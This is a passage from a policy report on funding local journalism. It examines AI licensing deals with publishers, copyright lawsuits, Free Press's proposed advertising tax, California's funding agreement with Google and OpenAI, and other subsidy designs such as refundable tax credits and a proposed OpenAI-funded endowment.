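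Free Press Action and the publishers are partly answering different questions. If payment is a debt for using somebody's property, it belongs to the owner of the articles, even if that is Rupert Murdoch and however he spends it. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei takes roughly this view of the money his company gets from OpenAI. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*, he said that a publisher should agree if the payment seems "a fair transaction price". If the purpose is to send more reporters to council meetings, licensing is a poor tool, because it pays for articles that already exist and pays the most to publishers with the most articles. Someone could consistently believe both that AI companies owe News Corp money and that paying it will do little for local news.

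### The copyright suits

Courts may decide how much publishers can demand. According to Axios' *Disney's landmark OpenAI deal comes as AI battle rages* (2025), Thomson Reuters won a ruling in February 2025 against Ross Intelligence, a competitor that had used its legal material, and Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion. Neither case settled whether a company may train a chatbot on news articles, because Ross was building a legal search tool and the Anthropic settlement was about pirated books. Press Gazette lists suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times and by newspapers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. In October 2026 USA Today Co, formerly Gannett, sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, and a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its case against OpenAI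 in May 2026 by signing a deal, according to the trade site Everything-PR, which called it the first reported settlement.

### Whether the money reaches small newsrooms

Lawsuits pressure AI companies to sign deals, so the money tends to go to publishers that can afford to sue. *Lawsuit or License?* noted that most publishers lack the means to pursue either a lawsuit or a license. Alden and USA Today Co have the means, and Free Press blames both for gutting local papers. If they win, copyright law won't require them to spend the damages on reporters.

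The number of publications with deals has grown. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 704 news brands worldwide thought to be in licensing or revenue-sharing deals in February 2025. That is fewer than half the number of American newspapers whose articles Russell and colleagues tested for AI text. The count also overstates how widely the money is spread, because a contract with one chain can add dozens of titles to the list but bring only a single payment to head office.

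By October 2026 Google alone had signed more than 400 publications worldwide to a pilot programme that pays for content to develop AI features. The figure comes from Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*, an article on the deals tracker kept by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The Tow Center's researchers still found "striking geographic inequities". Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which also gives grants to local newsrooms, has put considerable effort into licensing agreements with local news organisations. Some smaller publishers are therefore paid too, but most of the sums made public went to large companies, and it isn't clear from Google's total whether a typical small publication received enough to hire anybody.

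Small publishers could get more by negotiating together. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who opposed AB 886 on his blog BuzzMachine, has suggested a platform controlled by a coalition of publishers that would charge AI companies for members' articles based on use. Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of* describes groups that have begun to take similar approaches, including national bargaining organisations.

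American publishers that agree on a common price risk breaking antitrust law. The JCPA would have given them an exemption, which Free Press Action opposed because it expected the largest companies to use it. But News Corp has made an AI deal on its own, which a small weekly paper probably couldn't do. An exemption limited to small publishers would avoid much of the group's objection.

Reporters have even less information than small publishers about where the money goes. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in its staff's articles, so it can license them without paying the writers extra unless their contract requires it. AB 886 would have required each publisher to tell its staff within 30 days how it planned to spend the money, and to publish a yearly count of the journalists it had hired and dismissed. Private licensing deals carry no such legal duty. A union that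 wants a share may first have to find out how much the employer received.

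## Whether AI companies should fund local news, and how

AI companies pay publishers for existing articles through licensing deals. A tax could raise money from the same companies and let a public body decide which newsrooms get it. Free Press proposed a tax of this kind in February 2019, aimed at Facebook and Google.

### The targeted-advertising tax

Karr and Aaron (2019), in *Beyond Fixing Facebook*, asked Congress to tax targeted advertising, which uses data about people to choose the ads they see. Their first option was a 2 percent tax on online companies with more than $200 million a year in digital-ad revenue. They estimated it would raise more than $1.8 billion a year, which implies a taxable base of about $90 billion. The threshold would spare small and mid-sized publishers, but a large news site could still cross it. MediaPost's *Nonprofit Free Press Seeks To Tax Online Ads To Support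 News* (2019) warned of unforeseen consequences for digital publishers.

Karr and Aaron offered two other ways to raise about $2 billion. One was a 1 percent tax on all advertising, online and offline, which would fall on newspapers' own advertising unless Congress exempted it. The other was a 1.5 percent tax on the "taxable income" of platforms that depend on advertising. Taxable income is roughly profit, and the platforms would need about $133 billion of it for the tax to raise $2 billion. Karr and Aaron seem to have based their estimate on revenue instead. Elsewhere in the paper they insisted on taxing revenue, because companies can hide profits or move them abroad. By their figures, Facebook paid 4 percent in corporate income tax between 2007 and 2015, against an average of 27 percent for large US companies.

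Karr compared the proposal to a carbon tax. Oil companies profit from fuel while pollution harms other people, and in his view platforms profit from attention while misinformation and the loss of reporting harm other people. The comparison fits the spending better than the tax itself. A carbon tax gives companies a reason to pollute less, but a platform would pay the same 2 percent on an advertisement beside a hoax as on one beside a news story about the council, so the tax would mostly raise money to repair the harm.

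That money would go to a Public Interest Media Endowment, a new grant-making body with an independent board. It could pay for local start-ups, investigative reporting, media literacy and social networks that don't harvest data, so not all of it would reach reporters. If it all did, and each reporter cost $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, $1.8 billion would employ 18,000 people. The country now has eight local journalists per 100,000 residents, or about 27,000 in total. Returning to the 2002 level of forty per 100,000 would cost roughly $11 billion a year, assuming the same cost per reporter. Karr and Aaron acknowledged that $2 billion wasn't enough and that the tax would have to be combined with other funding.

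Facebook had recently promised $300 million for local journalism, and Google had announced similar plans. In the report's press release, Free Press (2019) quoted Aaron calling it "a dangerous game" to leave journalism's fate to Silicon Valley billionaires. He wanted "a publicly accountable system with a consistent funding mechanism" instead.

### Extending the tax to AI companies

Karr revived the idea in 2025, when he recommended "a small tax on advertising" to pay for news and civic information. He gave no rate and didn't mention AI companies in that passage. Free Press doesn't appear to have called for AI companies to fund local news. In 2019 Karr did say that the platforms, "plus anybody else getting rich off the attention economy", should pay. That remark was about companies that depend on advertising, so applying it to chatbots would be an inference.

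The 2019 tax would already apply to one of the largest AI companies. Google sells advertisements on its search pages, so it would pay whether a reader saw an AI summary or a list of links. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions to individuals and services to businesses, and an advertising tax would not apply to those sales. Under the first option, a chatbot company would owe nothing until its advertising revenue passed $200 million, however many newspaper articles its product used.

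Congress could tax revenue of every kind. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Two percent of that would be $2 billion, a little more than Free Press expected from the whole online-advertising industry in 2019 and nearly four times what CPB used to receive. The figure is only illustrative, because annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year and an American tax might not reach sales abroad. The Courier-Herald describes an Australian plan with a similar base, which would charge platforms 2.25 percent of their Australian revenue if they refused to make deals with publishers.

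A tax on all revenue is harder to defend as a charge for pollution, because much of what AI companies sell, such as help with programming, takes no readers from a newspaper. A charge for harm should depend on how many visits publishers lose, which nobody can measure well, while a charge for using reporting should depend on how much is used, which leads back to payment-for-use laws. A flat tax on revenue makes most sense if the reason is simply that the companies can afford it and the public needs the reporting. An opinion piece in Editor and Publisher argued along these lines that nobody has to prove technology companies evil to justify taxing them. However, this reasoning doesn't explain why AI companies should pay rather than banks or oil companies, which can also afford it.

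### California's agreement with Google

In 2024 California's legislature considered two bills that would have made technology companies help fund journalism. Free Press Action supported SB 1327, by state senator Steve Glazer, and opposed AB 886, which it expected to benefit the largest publishers. SB 1327 would have taxed digital-advertising revenue at 7.25 percent and used the money for tax credits to news organisations that employ journalists. It resembled the 2019 proposal, but its rate was more than three times as high and it would have funded tax credits instead of an endowment.

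Neither bill passed. Google spent $11 million lobbying against them, a record for the company according to CalMatters (2026), and removed links to news sites for some Californians as a test. That August Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 886, announced an agreement that replaced both bills. The parties included Governor Gavin Newsom's administration, publishers, Google and OpenAI. KQED's *California's Deal With Big Tech on Newsroom Funding Kills Revenue-Sharing Legislation* valued the agreement at $250 million over five years.

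The total looks less generous when broken down. Common Dreams' *California-Google Deal Called 'Disaster for Journalism and Good Government'* reported that the state would pay $70 million and Google $55 million into a fund at the University of California, Berkeley. Google would also continue $10 million a year in existing grants and give $12.5 million a year to an AI accelerator, a programme to help newsrooms and others experiment with AI. Over five years, that comes to $237.5 million. More than a quarter of it was for the accelerator, and about a fifth was for grants that Google already made.

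Google's new money for newsrooms averaged $11 million a year. In Canada, which has about as many people as California, a law makes Google pay roughly $74 million a year, according to ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*. The comparison weakens the case against payment-for-use laws, though Canada's law also led Meta to remove news there.

In Free Press' *Closed-Door Deal Between Google, Gov. Newsom and State Lawmakers* (2024), González called the funding "far too meager" and the funding period too short. She wanted any later plan to centre on community publishers, ethnic media and nonprofit newsrooms. Seven union leaders called the agreement a "shakedown", and Glazer complained that Meta and Amazon would pay nothing.

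Wicks had a reasonable defence of the deal. She told KQED that she didn't want a law that would spend five years in court while newsrooms closed. She told the Associated Press that she saw no path forward for her bill and that the money was "better than zero". Newsom liked that the deal required no new taxes. The publishers' association called it a first step, although its president thought the companies should have paid more.

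Her defence depended on the money arriving quickly, and it didn't. The state was supposed to pay $30 million in the first year, according to MediaPost's *Google Cuts Funding For California Newsrooms*. In May 2025 Newsom cut that to $10 million, citing the budget. Google had made its contribution conditional on the state's, so it paid $10 million instead of the planned $15 million. By January 2026 no newsroom had received any of the money, and Newsom's new budget proposal included no further funding.

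The programme then recovered somewhat. The state renamed it the California Civic Media Program and ran it through the governor's business office instead of Berkeley. In July Newsom announced another $20 million over two years, with Google matching it. The first awards came in November 2026, 27 months after the agreement. Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026) reported that over 60 percent of the recipients had fewer than ten staff. The average award is about $88,000, which might pay one reporter for a year. With the extension, the state and Google have committed about $60 million through 2028, just under half of the $125 million they promised the original fund.

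Free Press Action was fairly pleased with California's programme. Free Press' *California's Civic Media Program Marks Significant Progress Over Past Efforts* (2026) called it a "significant step forward", but objected that the size of most grants would depend on staff numbers. Only about 13 percent of the money was set aside for outlets with the greatest need, and larger outlets could get bigger grants from that pool too. Half of the money is a voluntary contribution from Google, of the kind Aaron warned against in 2019. Supporting the programme isn't quite inconsistent with that warning, since Karr and Aaron also welcomed "any investment in good reporting", but a voluntary contribution is very different from a tax.

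California will raise a larger sum from companies in general. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 2222, which gives news organisations refundable tax credits for employing journalists from 2027 to 2031. Because the credits are refundable, an outlet can receive cash even if it owes little or no tax, which helps nonprofits and papers that lose money. Peck (2026), in *California invests in local news*, put the expected total at more than $200 million, over three times the Civic Media Program's money so far. The state will fund the credits by ending a tax break on executive pay above $1 million, according to Rebuild Local News' *Historic Local News Coalition of National, State Organizations Urge Gov. Newsom*. Google may pay some of the extra tax, but so will other companies with highly paid executives.

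### Other ways to pay for reporters

Rebuild Local News sponsored AB 2222, and its president would like OpenAI's charitable arm to fund something similar nationwide. In *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, the president, Waldman (2025), noted that OpenAI planned to give its nonprofit about $100 billion of stock in the commercial company. He estimated that a tenth of that, held as a $10 billion endowment, could pay out $450 million a year. He would prefer to spend the annual payout on a subsidy for each local reporter a newsroom keeps or hires.

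This proposal avoids the free-rider problem in his argument that AI companies should pay out of self-interest, because a charity whose mission is to benefit humanity has no reason to avoid helping OpenAI's competitors. The endowment would still depend on a gift, and its value would depend on OpenAI's share price until the endowment sold the stock.

OpenAI's actual grants are much smaller. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, a philanthropy that supports nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its software. In July 2026 it renewed the arrangement with $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years. The new cash comes to $2.5 million a year, about 0.5% of what Waldman's endowment would pay. The first round reached 31 organisations and helped newsrooms build tools for translation, data analysis and fundraising. An OpenAI executive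 told Axios that these partnerships served the company's mission and weren't a commercial necessity. If so, OpenAI could end them with little harm to its business. The credits are useful, but they get newsrooms used to a product they may later have to buy.

Free Press has put more of its recent effort into civic information consortia. New Jersey created the first in 2018, and the 2019 report suggested that the national endowment could send block grants to bodies like it. In 2026, Free Press staff lobbied for two Pennsylvania bills, one for a grant-giving consortium and one for reporting fellowships. State representative Chris Rabb is the lead sponsor of both. A consortium could distribute revenue from a tax on AI companies as easily as an ordinary state appropriation.

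| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press' 2019 tax | Companies with large digital-ad revenue | An independent board | Mainly local and noncommercial news projects |
| AB 2222 | Companies with executive pay above $1 million | A formula in state law | Outlets that employ journalists |
| Waldman's endowment | OpenAI's nonprofit | Open, though he prefers a formula | Newsrooms, for each local reporter |
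| OpenAI's current grants | OpenAI | The American Journalism Project | Nonprofit local newsrooms |
| Pennsylvania consortium | The state, unless it finds another source | The consortium | Local reporting projects |

Waldman and Free Press disagree most about the last two columns. A subsidy for each reporter is simple and gives officials little chance to favour friendly outlets. But it gives nothing to a town with no newsroom, and unless the law prevents it, a hedge fund that owns a chain can lay off reporters and still claim for those who remain. Newsom signed AB 2222 but asked for changes to deal with the hedge funds. A consortium could pay for a reporter in a town that has none, but someone would have to decide which towns to fund.

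Free Press Action supported California's SB 1327, which based payments on headcount, but objected to Oregon's formula a year later. In California, it may have cared more about where the money came from than how it was distributed.

### Objections to public and company money

David Tangipa, a Republican in California's Assembly, said that the Civic Media Program "undermines the very independence of local media". In The Center Square's *CA legislature passes bill creating governor-overseen news subsidies*, he compared the program to the Washington Post's dependence on its owner, Jeff Bezos. His worry is fair, because the law gave the governor's business office discretion over the spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Approves $10 Million for Google News Partnership* (2025). The office handed the selection to the James B. McClatchy Foundation, with advice from news-industry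 leaders, but Governor Newsom still used the awards to contrast himself with Trump.

A formula like the one in AB 2222 reduces this danger more than Free Press' approach, which relies on judging need. Karr and Aaron wanted a politically diverse board that included journalists and members of the public, but they didn't specify who would appoint it. Even a good board doesn't protect the money itself, as CPB's closure showed. Despite its name, their endowment would apparently spend most of the tax revenue each year, so a hostile Congress could cut off its funding by repealing the tax. Saving the revenue would be safer but slower. Ten years of revenue at $1.8 billion a year would build a fund of $18 billion before investment gains, which would provide $810 million a year at the payout rate Waldman assumes.

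Lawsuits threaten state taxes more than a federal one. Maryland passed the country's first tax on digital advertising in 2021, and business groups soon sued. They argued in part that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states from singling out electronic commerce for taxes. That law doesn't bind Congress, so it wouldn't block the 2019 proposal, but it could have been a problem for SB 1327. Washington state legislators have considered a surcharge on platforms that might raise around $25 million a year, and it could face similar challenges. Wicks was right that litigation delays payment, but her agreement took more than two years to produce its first awards even without a lawsuit.

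Companies might also pass the tax on to their customers. If Google raised its prices by the full 2 percent, a shop that spends $10,000 a year on Google ads would pay $200 more. The same tax on AI revenue would add 40 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. Those costs are small, and the tax would raise about as much whoever bore it, but they weaken the claim that the polluter pays. Small publishers have more reason to worry, because many of them sell advertising space through Google. Google could recover the tax by taking a larger share of those sales, and the $200 million threshold wouldn't protect them.

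Newsrooms that take money from AI companies also have to report on them. In its article on the American Journalism Project, Axios disclosed that OpenAI helps pay for Axios's expansion into new cities, and said that Axios keeps its editorial independence. Disclosure helps readers judge a story, but they still won't know about stories that an editor decided not to pursue. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests putting a foundation between the company and the newsroom. The owner of an AI data centre would endow a local business reporter's job, and the foundation would choose which newsroom employs the reporter. This would work best if the owner gave the whole endowment at the start and couldn't take it back.

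A tax gives newsrooms more protection than a yearly grant because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes an article. The company can still lobby to prevent or repeal the tax. Google spent $11 million on lobbying in California, equal to a fifth of what it then promised the new fund.
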